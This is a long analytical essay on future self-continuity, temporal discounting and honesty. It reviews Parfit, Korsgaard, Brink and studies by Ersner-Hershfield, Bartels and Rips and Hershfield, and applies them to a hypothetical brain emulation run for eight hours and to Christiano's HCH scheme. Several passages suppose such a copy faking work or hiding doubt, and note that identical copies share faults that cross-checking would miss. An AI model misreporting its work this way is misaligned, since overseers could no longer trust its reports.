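# Future self-continuity, patience and honesty, and what they predict for an emulated person with no future

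## What is future self-continuity, and why ask about an emulated person?

Future self-continuity is the degree to which people feel similar or connected to the person they will be in the future, usually in ten years. Psychologists took the idea from philosophy, where Derek Parfit had argued that the ties between a person's present and future selves come in degrees. They first asked whether the strength of this feeling helps explain how patiently people behave, and later whether it helps explain how honestly they behave.

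A twenty-year-old student imagining herself at thirty might picture someone with her own tastes, friends and worries. Saving fifty dollars a month then feels like keeping the money for herself. It feels more like a donation if she pictures a near stranger with her name and medical records.

Some writers on artificial intelligence imagine running a human mind as software for a few hours to do a piece of work, and then deleting it. Such an emulated person would know that it had hardly any future. If human patience and honesty depend on a tie to a future self, there is reason to worry about the quality of its work. Its short life may matter little, though, if they depend mostly on habit or on concern for other people. Nobody has emulated a person, so every claim about one is an inference from measurements of ordinary human beings.

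### The circles scale

The usual measure of future self-continuity comes from Ersner-Hershfield, Garton and colleagues (2009), in *Don't stop thinking about tomorrow*. They adapted a 1992 picture scale by Aron, Aron and Smollan that measures how close one person feels to another.

Respondents see seven pairs of circles. In each pair, one circle stands for the present self and the other for the self ten years from now. The circles do not overlap in the first pair, overlap a little more in each pair after that, and nearly coincide in the seventh. Respondents pick the pair that best shows how similar they feel to their self in ten years, then choose from the same pairs again to show how connected they feel to that self. Each answer gives a number from one to seven. There are no right answers, because the scores measure only how respondents feel.

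Feeling connected to a future self doesn't require feeling similar to it. A medical student may expect to be very different at thirty and still feel closely tied to that future doctor, because so much of what she does now is for that doctor's benefit. Ersner-Hershfield and colleagues asked about both similarity and connection, and also had people rate how much they cared about and liked their future selves. In their second and third studies, though, they used only the similarity answer. A high score in those studies therefore means felt similarity, which is narrower than the term "future self-continuity" suggests.

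No pair of circles on the scale overlaps completely, so people who see their future self as the same person they are now have no way to say so, though the psychologists suspected that adding such an option would change little. They chose a ten-year span because they feared that over a shorter one most people would answer near the top of the scale. The standard wording has no clear meaning for a person with eight hours to live, because there will be nobody in ten years for them to feel similar to.

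### Discounting, with one worked choice

Patience in this research mostly means a low rate of temporal discounting. To discount a reward is to give it less value because it comes later. Psychologists often describe the loss of value with a hyperbola:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the amount of the reward, D is the delay, and V is what the delayed reward is worth to the person today. The discount rate k differs from person to person, and the higher it is, the faster value falls as the delay grows.

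Suppose the student can have $40 today or $60 in 50 days, roughly the size of the choices in the 2009 studies. If her k is 0.005 per day, the $60 is worth 60 / (1 + 0.25) = $48 to her now, so she waits. If her k is 0.02, it is worth 60 / (1 + 1) = $30, so she takes the $40. At k = 0.01, it is worth exactly $40, and she has no preference. Her choice therefore shows only whether her k is above or below 0.01. Researchers either offer many choices with different sums and delays to narrow the range, or count how often a person prefers to wait, as Ersner-Hershfield and colleagues did with a set of 21 choices.

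A hyperbola is steep at the start and then flattens, so adding the same delay to two payments can change which one a person prefers. With k at 0.02, the student takes $40 now over $60 in 50 days. If both payments are pushed back by 100 days, the $40 is worth 40 / 3, about $13.30, and the $60 is worth 60 / 4 = $15. She now prefers to wait for the $60, although the gap between the payments is still 50 days. This switch cannot happen in the standard economic model, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1937, because every further period of delay shrinks value by the same proportion.

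Neither formula explains why a person discounts. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later outcome, including doubt that it will come and the expectation that one's tastes will change. They use "time preference" only for preferring to have the same benefit sooner. In 1834, the Scottish economist John Rae listed the uncertainty of life among the things that discourage saving. "Sailors and soldiers are prodigals," he wrote. A sailor who spends all his pay in port may feel very close to his older self but doubt that he will live to become him. His choices about money would look impatient, but he would answer the circles scale as a prudent man might.

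### What an emulated person would be

A program can imitate someone without having anything like that person's mind. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs by any means, and an emulation only if it produces them through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which could reproduce the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing.

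This is why studies of human beings might bear on an emulated person. If the same internal causes are at work, whatever makes a woman careful or careless at her desk should also affect her emulation, at least when it starts to run. That is a large assumption, and Zanichelli and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether an emulation would preserve a personality. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, researchers have basic models of nearly all the neurons in a roundworm and a fruit fly, but the emulation of a human brain is probably still a few decades away.

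### HCH, or a person who consults copies of herself

The best-known scheme for putting such people to work, at least as a thought experiment, comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), a post the researcher Paul Christiano first published in 2016, describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question by perfectly imitating what Hugh would answer if he had the machine too. So Hugh consults a copy of Hugh, who can consult a further copy, and so on without end. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano offered HCH as the best available way to define a person's enlightened judgment precisely, but admitted that it had plenty of problems.

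In the discussion under the post, a commenter called Vaniver used the example of a mathematical conjecture to explain what the copies do. The Hugh at the top cannot prove the conjecture, but he sees that he could if he had three smaller results, so he gives each one to a separate copy. Those copies may split their problems again, until a copy further down gets a question small enough to settle and hands back the proof. Each Hugh then builds his own answer from the ones he receives. A copy who gets stuck can report that he made no progress. Vaniver also pointed out that the arrangement fails if Hugh habitually passes each question on unchanged, because this creates an endless chain of Hughs in which nobody does any work.

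Another commenter, cousin_it, asked about a version with ten levels, in which each person has one day to think and can ask the level below ten questions. If every copy used all ten questions, the tree would contain 1,111,111,111 people. Christiano guessed that such a tree might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, depending on the human, but said it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

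HCH is an ideal and does not need emulated people. The versions that Christiano thought someone might build approximate it with prediction algorithms, reinforcement learning or markets. But people who discuss HCH often picture the copies as persons. Ben Pace's *Humans Consulting HCH*, a short reference entry with the same title as the post, describes humans who consult simulations of themselves. In a text on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls a conversation in which Christiano described people "living for a single day" as the parts of such a system. That description is very close to the case at issue here.

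Christiano's hopes for the scheme depend on the human being "suitably prudent and wise". We can infer from the structure of the tree that every copy needs to work carefully and report truthfully. A Hugh in the middle has only one day, so he cannot redo the work of the ten copies below him. He can check some answers quickly, such as a short proof, but he must take others mostly on trust, such as a report that a copy searched for a counterexample all afternoon and found none. If that report is false, the error goes into his answer, and from there into the answer above.

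Hugh can put the same question to three copies and compare the results, which will probably reveal a random mistake in one of them. A shared fault is a more serious problem, because the copies are all the same man in nearly the same position. If knowing that he has one day to live makes one copy a little inclined to cut corners, it makes the others inclined to as well, and three copies who each skipped the dull part may still give the same answer.

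### The copy

A single case is easier to think about than a billion. Suppose a company scans the brain of an engineer and runs the emulation for eight hours on one question: does this design for a footbridge contain a dangerous error? At the end of the day the operators keep the written answer and delete everything else. The engineer herself went home after the scan and lives on, with no memory of those eight hours. Call the emulated person the copy. It remembers the engineer's life up to the scan, and it knows what will happen at the end of the day. (For HCH this last point is less clear. One of the commenters asked whether a Hugh far down the tree would know which Hugh he was.)

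Patience must mean something slightly different for the copy than for the student with her $60. She waits and then collects. If the copy chose the later sum, nobody would be left to collect it in 50 days, unless the engineer counts as its future self. The copy could still show ordinary patience within the day by doing the tedious work in the morning to have an easier afternoon. But the patience that matters to the company is the willingness to make an effort now for a result that other people will use later. In the sixth hour, the copy has forty load calculations to check by hand, and any benefit will go to strangers who cross the bridge years later. It is far from clear that a person's readiness to wait for her own money predicts her readiness to do this kind of work, so the discounting research may not apply to the copy.

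For the copy, honesty means not faking work and not hiding doubt. It should not write that it checked all forty calculations when it stopped at thirty. If it never understood a joint in the design, it should say so, even though "the design is sound" reads better. The copy would gain very little from lying, perhaps an hour's rest or the satisfaction of seeming competent. It would also risk very little, because it will no longer exist by the time anyone finds out.

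### Four meanings of "no future"

The phrase "no future" covers several facts about the copy that can vary separately.

One question is whether a future self will exist at the later date. The student will, barring accidents, turn thirty, but the copy's run stops after eight hours. It is debatable whether the engineer who lives on is in some sense the copy's future self.

A person can have a future self without having much time left. A patient whose doctors expect her to live six months still has a future self who will wake up in the same bed tomorrow. Similarly, the copy at nine in the morning has a future self at four in the afternoon, and it can make that self's day better or worse.

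The circles scale measures only how connected a person feels to their future self, which is separate from how much future they expect to have. The student can be quite sure of reaching thirty and still pick the pair of circles that do not touch, and a dying man can feel entirely at one with the person he will be next month.

Finally, people don't always bear the consequences of what they do. A tourist who leaves no tip in a town she will never revisit won't meet the waiter again, even though she has decades ahead of her and may feel very close to her future self.

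Deletion shortens the copy's future, removes nearly all the consequences it would face, and leaves the existence of a later self in doubt. It does not settle how connected the copy feels to the engineer at home. The copy might feel as close to her as she feels to herself next week, or it might feel that she has nothing to do with it. An experiment that makes students feel closer to their selves at thirty changes only this felt connection, not their life expectancy or their chances of getting caught in a lie.

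## Why might patience depend on a tie to one's future self?

The argument goes back to Joseph Butler, a clergyman who thought it absurd. In the seventeenth century, John Locke had explained personal identity by consciousness. Some later writers argued that because consciousness changes from moment to moment, the person must change with it, so nobody strictly lasts from one day to the next. In *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed* (1736), Butler reasoned that if tomorrow's self is only similar to today's, then today's self has no more stake in what happens to tomorrow's than in what happens to anyone else.

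Butler meant this as a refutation. He cared about whether we will live after death, and that question loses its interest if the person in the next world is merely someone like us. He also thought nobody could live by the theory, because no person "in his wits" would look after his health or affairs any differently if he suspected he would be someone else tomorrow.

Derek Parfit, writing some 250 years later, accepted a milder version of the premise and asked how much of Butler's conclusion followed.

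### Connectedness and continuity

*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) compares a person's survival to a nation's. After the Norman Conquest, some of England's people and institutions carried on and others did not. Parfit argued that once we know these details, there is nothing left to find out about whether the old nation "really" survived. He thought a person's identity over time likewise consists of physical and psychological links, with no deep further fact behind them. He called this view Reductionist.

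He distinguished two psychological relations. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait. It comes in degrees. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of such links. A woman of seventy may remember nothing of a particular day when she was twenty, but if she has remembered the previous day on every day since, a chain of memory still connects her to it.

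In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) concluded that both the chain and direct connections matter, and he knew of no argument for ranking one above the other. He asked us to imagine losing, within two days, every memory except those of tomorrow. The chain would be unbroken, yet most of us would be appalled. Most of us would also be sorry to lose our present loves and aims, even gradually.

### From weaker links to less concern

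The Extreme Claim, as Parfit called it, is that if there is no deep further fact, we have no reason to be specially concerned about our own futures. This is close to Butler's conclusion, and the philosopher John Perry held something like it. Perry thought he had some reason to prevent anybody's pain, but no extra reason to prevent his own unless it would get in the way of his projects. According to the Moderate Claim, connectedness and continuity do give us a reason for special concern.

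Parfit thought that a reasonable person could hold either claim, and he admitted that he had no argument to refute either. *Personal Identity and Rationality* (Parfit, 1982) had been bolder. It compared the further fact to the sun and the psychological links to a daytime moon, which may dominate the sky once the sun sets. When Parfit repeated the image two years later, he conceded that an opponent could answer that night is not day.

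Parfit's case for discounting the future starts from the Moderate Claim and opposes a principle he found in the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, that a rational person cares equally about all parts of his future. Parfit granted, for the sake of argument, that it is irrational to care less about something merely because it is further off. But he argued that connectedness is one of our two reasons for caring about our futures, and that it usually weakens over long periods, so it cannot be irrational to care less about a self we will be less connected to. Urminsky and Bartels, in *Identity, Personal Continuity, and Psychological Connectedness across Time and over Transformation*, trace the idea to an article Parfit published in 1971.

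This discount rate depends on how connected a person is to her future self, rather than on time itself. It would hardly apply over the near future, since she is almost as closely connected to herself next month as to herself tomorrow, but it could be large over forty years.

The step from "less connected" to "less concern" is the weak point. In 1982 Parfit supported it with a general principle that people may reasonably give an important relation less weight where it is weaker. Shelly Kagan objected that this begs the question, because a defender of equal concern believes that connectedness in ordinary lives is an exception to the principle, and repeating the principle doesn't show otherwise. Parfit agreed, and compared his old argument to insisting that the last marble in a jar must be white because all the marbles are white. He relied instead on comparisons with friendship, debt and complicity,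 which most people think matter less when they are weaker, and on a direct appeal to intuition about a day's pain tomorrow and a day's pain in forty years. The comparisons are persuasive, but they give a reader who doesn't already share the intuition little reason to accept it.

He had a better answer to the objection that all of my future is equally *mine*. All of a man's relatives are equally his relatives, in the sense that a distant cousin is as truly a relative as a daughter. Even birds are his relatives in this sense, because they share an ancestor with him. If he leaves most of his money to his children, being related to him doesn't entitle the cousins or the birds to equal shares.

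### A simple model

We can put the idea into a formula:

V = d(t) × c(t) × u

Here u is the benefit to the later self, and t is the time until it arrives. The factor d(t) covers the ordinary reasons for discounting, such as interest and the risk that the benefit never arrives. The factor c(t) is the strength of the person's tie to the self who will receive it, from 0 for no tie to 1 for a tie as strong as the one to herself today. Bartels and Rips, in *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice* (2010), likewise treat the value of a later benefit as depending on both distance in time and distance between selves. Multiplying d(t) by c(t) is a simplification.

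Suppose a student will receive $100 in ten years, and let dollars stand in for benefit. At 3% a year, d is 1 / 1.03¹⁰, or about 0.74.

| Tie to the self in ten years (c) | Value of the $100 today | Yearly discount rate an observer would infer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about $74 | 3% |
| 0.8 | about $60 | about 5.3% |
| 0.4 | about $30 | about 12.9% |
| 0 | $0 | no finite rate |

The last column shows why choices about money cannot test the idea by themselves. A student who values the $100 at $30 may feel distant from her later self, or she may feel perfectly close to her and discount time at 12.9%. To tell which, researchers need a separate measure of c, which the circles scale is supposed to supply. They also have to account for u, because if the student expects to be rich at thirty, $100 will do less for her then, however close she feels to her later self.

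Connection can also make a person's choices inconsistent over time. If we leave out the 3%, the student's tie might be 0.8 over ten years and 0.4 over twenty, weakening slowly at first and then faster. She can have $100 in ten years or $150 in twenty. Today these are worth $80 and $60 to her, so she picks the $100. Ten years later, the $100 is worth its full amount, but the $150 is only ten years away and worth $120, so she would rather wait. A trader could charge her a fee for the first choice and another for reversing it. This is a real problem for the view. Parfit's defenders can say that neither choice was a mistake, because the woman of thirty is closer to the woman of forty than the student was.

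When c is 0, the product is 0, and the student has no self-interested reason to save for that later self, but other reasons remain. If she would give up $10 today to hand a stranger $100 today, then at 3% she should be willing to give up about $7 today for a stranger to get $100 in ten years. She can extend the same kindness to a later self who feels like a stranger. She may also want that self to finish things she has started. *Prudence and Perdurance*, a paper on the theory that people are made up of stages in time, argues that such purely instrumental reasons are enough to justify caring for one's later stages. The copy's reasons to care about the strangers who will cross the footbridge it is checking also don't depend on c.

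The formula leaves out whether we like what our future self will be, which Parfit insisted partly determines how much we value that self. He imagined that hypnosis had rid him of his laziness, his fear of flying, his nicotine addiction and all memory of a wretched life. He would be much less connected to the man who woke up, and he would be glad of it. A single number for connection cannot show this. c = 0 also does not describe a person who has only lost every direct link to her later self, because a chain of continuity would still join them, and Parfit considered that a reason for concern too.

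### Imprudence as a wrong to someone

Parfit's example of imprudence is a boy who starts smoking, knowing but hardly caring that he may suffer for it fifty years later. If people may care less about their future selves when they are less connected to them, the boy is irrational only if he discounts his future suffering too steeply. Parfit admitted that his theory had yet to explain how steep is too steep.

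He didn't want to excuse the boy, so he proposed treating great imprudence as morally wrong. The boy's attitude to the old man he will become resembles his attitude to his friends' aged parents, and it would be wrong to give one of those parents a painful and early death for the sake of a few cigarettes. Like future generations, future selves have no vote and cannot defend themselves. We might condemn the boy because he adds to total suffering, or because he has a special duty to his later self, like a parent's duty to a child.

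We generally think that people may act foolishly with their own lives, but that others may stop them from committing serious wrongs. Parfit accepted that his view therefore strengthened the case for coercing people for their own good, though he added that people do better to learn from their own mistakes and that outsiders find it hard to know what counts as a mistake.

It also means that someone with a weak tie to her later self may still save, out of the same conscience that stops her from robbing her neighbours. A low c predicts that she will neglect her old age only if nothing else motivates her to save.

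### Korsgaard: an agent needs a future

Butler and Parfit both begin with a present self and ask why it should care about a later one. Christine Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), thinks this is the wrong place to begin.

Korsgaard first asks what makes you one person *now*. One patient, whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerves between the two halves of his brain, tried to hug his wife with one arm and fend her off with the other. If the halves of your brain constantly disagreed like this, you would get nothing done. You have only one body to act with, so you must settle on one course. You also have to think of yourself as choosing between your desires, instead of waiting to see which one moves you to act. In her view, these practical needs make you one agent, whatever the metaphysical facts.

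Korsgaard extends the argument over time, since careers, friendships and families take years. Learning the bones of the hand tonight makes sense for a medical student only as part of becoming a doctor, so the student already has to identify with that future doctor. Korsgaard concludes that the idea of a "merely present self" with interests of its own has no clear sense. She argues that having one life to lead is what makes someone one person, whereas people usually suppose the reverse.

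Korsgaard also disagrees with Parfit about which links count most. In her view, a belief that a person has thought through and endorsed is more that person's own than one picked up in childhood and never examined. A drastic change need not break the tie to a future self if the person brings it about, but it might if a surgeon imposes it. In the model, this would mean calculating c differently, with extra weight for links that people have formed through their own thought and choices.

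Korsgaard anticipates the reply that if unity is only a requirement for getting things done, it need not belong to individual human beings, since groups can also act as one. She agrees that states and corporations do, but says that, given present technology, the human body is the basic unit of action. Her conditions for being one person depend on a shared life, so a person whom a machine replaced with a fresh replica every year would still count as one person, but many replicas existing side by side would not, because they would not necessarily share a life.

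Parfit has another reply that I think she does not meet, or at least not in this argument: plans come in different lengths.

A boy can need his self of next year to finish school, and his self at thirty to have a career, without needing his self at seventy for anything he now cares about. Korsgaard's argument shows that c cannot be 0 for everyone who has plans, but not that it must be 1 at every distance.

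### Brink: the same person pays and collects

Equal concern for all parts of a life requires c to be 1 at every distance. David Brink defends this requirement in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* (2010). Under it, the timing of a benefit or harm does not matter in itself. His everyday example is going to the dentist now to avoid worse pain later.

The requirement lets a person treat different parts of her life unequally in many ways. She can give less weight to a distant benefit because she might not live to enjoy it. She can spend more on the prime of life if she will get more out of the money then. She can even prefer her good years to come last, if a life that improves is better as a whole. Brink can therefore accept almost everything in d and u. The sailor who spends his pay because he expects to drown may be rational by this standard.

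Brink describes a traditional justification for patience based on compensation. Many philosophers object to making one person suffer so that another can gain more, because the first person gets nothing back. Within a single life, the person who makes the sacrifice also gets the reward, so the objection does not apply.

Parfit can answer that this assumes what he disputes. "The same person gets the reward" is true in the way that the cousins are equally relatives, and if the links between the earlier and later self are weak, the compensation may be weak too. This reply is consistent but awkward, because the more a later self resembles another person, the more saving for old age looks like charity, and few people who pay into a pension think of it that way.

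Intuition does not settle whether rationality requires equal concern for all parts of one's life. Sidgwick called such concern perhaps the most prominent element in the common notion of rationality. Scheffler (2021), in *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, replies that Sidgwick was almost certainly mistaken, since most of us have robust preferences that conflict with it. Still, people can have preferences they think foolish, as many smokers do.

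Changing values make equal concern harder to defend. Brink's earlier article *Prudence and Authenticity* (2003) discusses the conflict between a young person's ideals and the comfort and security the same person will want in middle age. In Parfit's version, a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit large estates and plans to give them to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her. Equal concern seems to require him to take seriously the wishes of the landowner he may become, but he regards that man as a corrupted successor, and it is hard to call him irrational for it.

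### What people may do and what they do

Parfit argued that people may rationally care less about future selves to whom they are less connected, though on his revised theory they need not. Psychologists have borrowed the idea to make a different claim, that people do care less about such selves and that this partly explains their impatience. Either claim could be true without the other. Sidgwick could have accepted the psychologists' claim and still thought people irrational for caring less, and Parfit could be right even if nobody cares less.

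Researchers have sometimes conflated the two claims. Bartels and Rips describe an early study that found almost no correlation between felt similarity and discounting. Another researcher concluded from it that Parfit's notion of identity does not underlie discounting. That result is evidence against only the psychological claim. A positive correlation would not establish even that claim, because the weaker connection would also have to *cause* the impatience. Butler also made a psychological prediction, that no sane person would change his conduct because of such a theory. Parfit's experience partly supports this prediction. When he stopped believing in the further fact, he became less concerned about his own future, but he still cared far more about it than about a stranger's, and he expected this to remain so because of evolution.

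The two claims also involve different quantities. Parfit's connectedness depends on how many links there will really be between a person's present and future selves, while the circles scale measures how close the person feels to her future self. A student might be sure that at thirty she will be a stranger to her present self, and then hardly change. If the psychological claim is right, she will save as though the tie were weak. Brink distinguishes the reasons that the facts give us from the reasons that our beliefs give us. On that distinction, even if Parfit is right, only the student's beliefs would excuse her for saving so little.

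People can also feel closely connected to a future self who will be very different from them. Urminsky and Bartels report that changes people expect or want do little to weaken their sense of being the same person, even though such changes reduce the overlap that Parfit's theory counts. The medical student who looks forward to becoming a very different woman may feel fully connected to her, and save accordingly.

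## Do people who feel less connected to their future selves save less?

Shane Frederick, the first researcher to look for this link, found almost none. In his dissertation, *Discounting, Time Preference, and Identity* (1999), he wanted to estimate how much discounting a view of persons like Parfit's might justify. As Bartels and Rips describe the study, participants rated how similar they were to themselves at various points in the past and future, such as 20 years from now, and named the sum at each date that would be worth as much to them as $100 tomorrow. People who expected to be much the same in 20 years were about as impatient over those 20 years as people who expected to be very different.

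Researchers usually report such results as correlations, which range from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means the two measures have no straight-line relationship, and the square of the correlation is the share of variation they have in common. Frederick's correlations were close to 0 for most delays.

### Three small studies with the circles scale

Ten years later, Ersner-Hershfield and colleagues got a different answer with the circles scale. They thought pictures might give people a more concrete way to report what they felt.

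In the first study, Stanford undergraduates filled in the scale, and 65 of them came back at least a week later to fill it in again and make the 21 hypothetical choices about money. Similarity scores from the first session correlated 0.42 with the number of larger, later sums the students chose. The scores therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in that number, which is a lot for a single question about a feeling.

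In the second study, the researchers picked one of each person's choices at random and paid out 18% of it in real money, by post on the later date if the person had chosen to wait. The correlation was 0.30. With only 40 participants, that is significant at the usual 5% level only in a one-sided test, so this is weak support. The same people also judged whether each of 96 trait words described them now and, separately, whether it would describe them in ten years. Those who felt more similar to their future selves gave the same answer both times for more of the words (a correlation of 0.34), which suggests that the circle ratings partly reflect how much people expect to change.

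In the third study, 155 adults from the San Francisco Bay Area, aged 20 to 86, reported what they owned, including homes, bank accounts and investments. People who felt more similar to their future selves tended to have more assets, with a correlation of 0.34. Older people have had longer to save and also tend to feel more similar to their future selves. When the researchers adjusted for age, the correlation fell to 0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in assets. Similarity had no clear relation to debts, but I would not read much into that because the debts included mortgages, and a prudent homeowner can owe a lot.

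### Is the future self a stranger?

In the same year, Ersner-Hershfield, Wimmer and Knutson looked for this link in the brain. Earlier studies had found that the rostral anterior cingulate, a region near the front of the brain, responds more when people judge themselves than when they judge others. In *Saving for the future self* (2009), the researchers scanned participants to compare the region's responses to the present self and the future self. The size of the difference predicted how steeply participants discounted future money when tested a week later.

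Psychologists often cite this study as evidence that people think of their future selves as strangers. But Bixter and colleagues note in *A test of a triadic conceptualization of future self-identification* (2020) that researchers still disagree about where in the brain the resemblance lies. Similar activity in one region is also weak evidence of a similar attitude, because the region might respond less to anything that is hard to picture, including oneself in ten years.

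Pronin and Ross reported behavioural evidence for the same idea in 2006. People imagining a distant birthday tended to see the scene from outside, as if watching somebody else. They also explained their future behaviour more by character and less by circumstances, as we tend to do with other people's behaviour. Adelina and Feldman repeated and extended this work in 2021 and described their findings as mixed. Theirs is the only replication listed in *Temporal differences in trait self-ascription*, FORRT's entry in a public atlas of replications. The claim that we see our future selves as other people is therefore less secure than its frequent repetition suggests.

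### Comparing people, or comparing one person's years

Bartels and Rips suspected that Frederick had made the wrong comparison. He had asked whether people who expect to change little in 20 years are more patient over those years than people who expect to change a lot. But two people may use the rating scale differently, so that a drop of 20 points for one means the same as a drop of 8 for the other. Bartels and Rips instead compared each person only with herself, across different periods. They asked, for example, whether someone who expects to change most in the next five years is also most impatient over those five years.

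They tested this on 39 Northwestern University undergraduates, who rated how connected they felt to themselves at six dates up to 40 years away and named the sums of money they would value equally at those dates. For the typical student, the correlation between loss of connection and impatience was 0.65. The researchers got 0.91 when they analysed Frederick's data in a similar way.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The students expected their connection to their future selves to fall fastest in the early years and then level off, and their impatience followed the same pattern. Bartels and Rips acknowledge that anything else with that pattern would also correlate with impatience, including how long a stretch of years feels. When they analysed their own data using Frederick's method, they too found little, with a significant correlation (0.34) only at the five-year delay.

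In their second study, 28 students set the overlap of two circles on a screen and traded good days at work as well as money. They imagined a lifelong job with as many hateful days as enjoyable ones, and said how many extra good days in a later year would match a given number sooner. Good days can't be invested, so a wish to invest them can't explain a preference for having them early. Typical correlations within a person ranged from 0.36 to 0.45, depending on the reward and the method. Of 24 correlations between people, one was significant, which is about what chance would produce. With 28 students, though, a correlation must reach about 0.37 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest link.

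The intervals in both studies also grew longer as they became more distant, so Bartels and Rips ran a follow-up with 53 students and equal intervals of seven years. The typical correlation was 0.34. It dropped to a nonsignificant 0.11 when students directly rated the connection between their selves at the two ends of each interval, such as in 21 years and in 28. Bartels and Rips suggest that people find it hard to compare two future selves.

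Lu and Loeckenhoff (2024), in a conference abstract titled *Age Differences in the Temporal Patterns of Self-Continuity and Temporal Discounting*, also found no significant relation in a larger comparison between people. They asked 461 American adults aged 18 to 96 how connected they felt to their future selves and how much they valued delayed money, at distances from six months to ten years, and fitted a hyperbola to each person's answers on each measure. Both curves were flatter in older people, but the steepness of one did not significantly predict the steepness of the other. In a sample of that size, a simple correlation of 0.1 would normally be significant, so a link as strong as the one in the Stanford studies should have been visible. However, a curve fitted to only four distances is a noisy measure, and the noise could have hidden a real relation.

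To predict how the copy will behave, the company needs to know whether an engineer becomes less patient when her own future shrinks to eight hours. We can't answer that from weak correlations between people, which only show whether an engineer who feels close to her older self is more patient than her colleagues.

### Choosing for people who will change

Bartels and Rips invented six 20-year-old characters to separate loss of connection from the passing of time. Each would go through one upheaval, such as a religious conversion or a return home after being kidnapped, and two minor events, such as developing a taste for rice dishes. The upheaval came after 10, 20 or 30 years, depending on the character. In the third study, students rated how connected each character would be to their later selves. They then chose between sums of money as if they were that character, for example $1,650 in 5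 years or $4,740 in 15.

On a patience scale from 1 to 4, the students averaged 2.86 for periods that contained an upheaval and 3.18 for periods that did not. They wanted the character to have the money before the upheaval.

A kidnapping might also make a payment less likely to arrive or leave a person less interested in money. For the fourth study, Bartels and Rips therefore used upheavals that other students had rated as having little effect on either, such as learning that one was adopted or receiving a cancer diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. The difference shrank by half, to 2.96 versus 3.11, but remained significant.

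The fifth study replaced money with days off and extra working days. As predicted, students gave the characters their days off before an upheaval. They were also slightly more willing to leave extra work until after the upheaval, but that difference was not statistically significant on its own.

These results are the paper's best evidence that connection itself matters, because the timing of the upheavals varied independently of everything else that changes with age. But they show what students think a person facing an upheaval should choose, and people's views about what is prudent can have little influence on their own spending. The students had also just rated how much each upheaval would change that person.

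### Six thousand Americans

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small groups, mostly students at selective universities. *Exploring the distribution and correlates of future self-continuity* (Hershfield, Brimhall and Kerbel, 2025) provides a much better test of the link with saving. (Hershfield is the Ersner-Hershfield of the 2009 papers.) It uses data from 6,394 adults surveyed by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in late 2016, weighted to represent the country.

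The survey used a numerical scale instead of the circles. It asked people to think of their personality, values, ambitions and so on, and to rate their connection to the person they expected to be in five years, from 0 for "completely different" to 100 for "exactly the same". The average was 68, but the most common answer was 100, and answers also bunched at 0 and in the middle.

People who gave higher ratings had more savings, which the survey recorded in seven bands from nothing to $75,000 or more. Before any adjustment, people whose ratings were one standard deviation higher (about 33 points) had roughly 70% higher odds of being above any given savings threshold. That figure fell to about 14% when Hershfield and colleagues adjusted for age, income, education, ethnicity and gender, and also for skill with numbers, financial knowledge, confidence in reaching financial goals, planning, saving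 habits and day-to-day management of money.

In plainer terms, with everything else equal, people one standard deviation above the average were 3.4 percentage points more likely to have at least $1,000 saved. Since the average is 68 and the scale stops at 100, one standard deviation above it is practically the top of the scale. So this compares people who expect no change at all with people in the middle. (The paper also gives an increase of 0.20 percentage points for each point on the scale, which would add up to more than 6. The coefficient in its table agrees with the smaller figure.)

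The result was similar for financial well-being, measured with ten statements such as "I could handle a major unexpected expense". People whose rating was one standard deviation higher scored about 3.4 points higher before adjustment and 1.1 points higher after it. People over 75 scored 6 points higher than people aged about 50, and people earning over $150,000 scored about 4 points higher than those earning $50,000 to $60,000.

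The adjusted figures may be too low, because one of the controls was agreement with "Putting money into savings is a habit for me". If feeling close to her future self makes a woman save, it presumably does so by giving her a habit of saving, so controlling for the habit removes part of the effect the researchers were looking for. The unadjusted figures are too high because they attribute any effects of age and income to connection with the future self. Adjusting only for age, income and education would probably give figures somewhere in between.

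Other results from the survey are harder to dismiss. The connection rating correlated only 0.09 with the habit of saving and not at all with the tendency to plan. Hershfield and colleagues call the lack of correlation with planning "curious" and suggest that people can learn to plan regardless of how they feel about the future. That may be so, but if concern for a later self drives prudence, we would expect people who feel more of it to plan more.

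The association in this large, representative sample is therefore small but unlikely to be due to chance. A company looking for a thrifty engineer would learn far more from candidates' bank statements than from their ratings of how connected they feel to their future selves. There appears to be no meta-analysis of how connection relates to saving or discounting, so this survey is the best single guide to the size of the link.

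### What a score measures

The correlations may be small partly because the measures are noisy. When Ersner-Hershfield and colleagues gave the same 65 students the circles scale twice, the two similarity scores correlated 0.66. They call this high, but it means the scores shifted a good deal in a short time for what is supposed to be a stable trait. If all of that shift were random error, a perfect measure of similarity would raise the correlation with assets in the third study from 0.34 to about 0.42.

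Their first study also asked about connection, caring and liking, which makes it possible to see how much the choice of question matters.

| How the student felt about the self in ten years | Correlation between the two sessions | Correlation with patience at least a week later (65 students) | Correlation with patience in the same session (93 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
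| Connected | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Caring | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Liking | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

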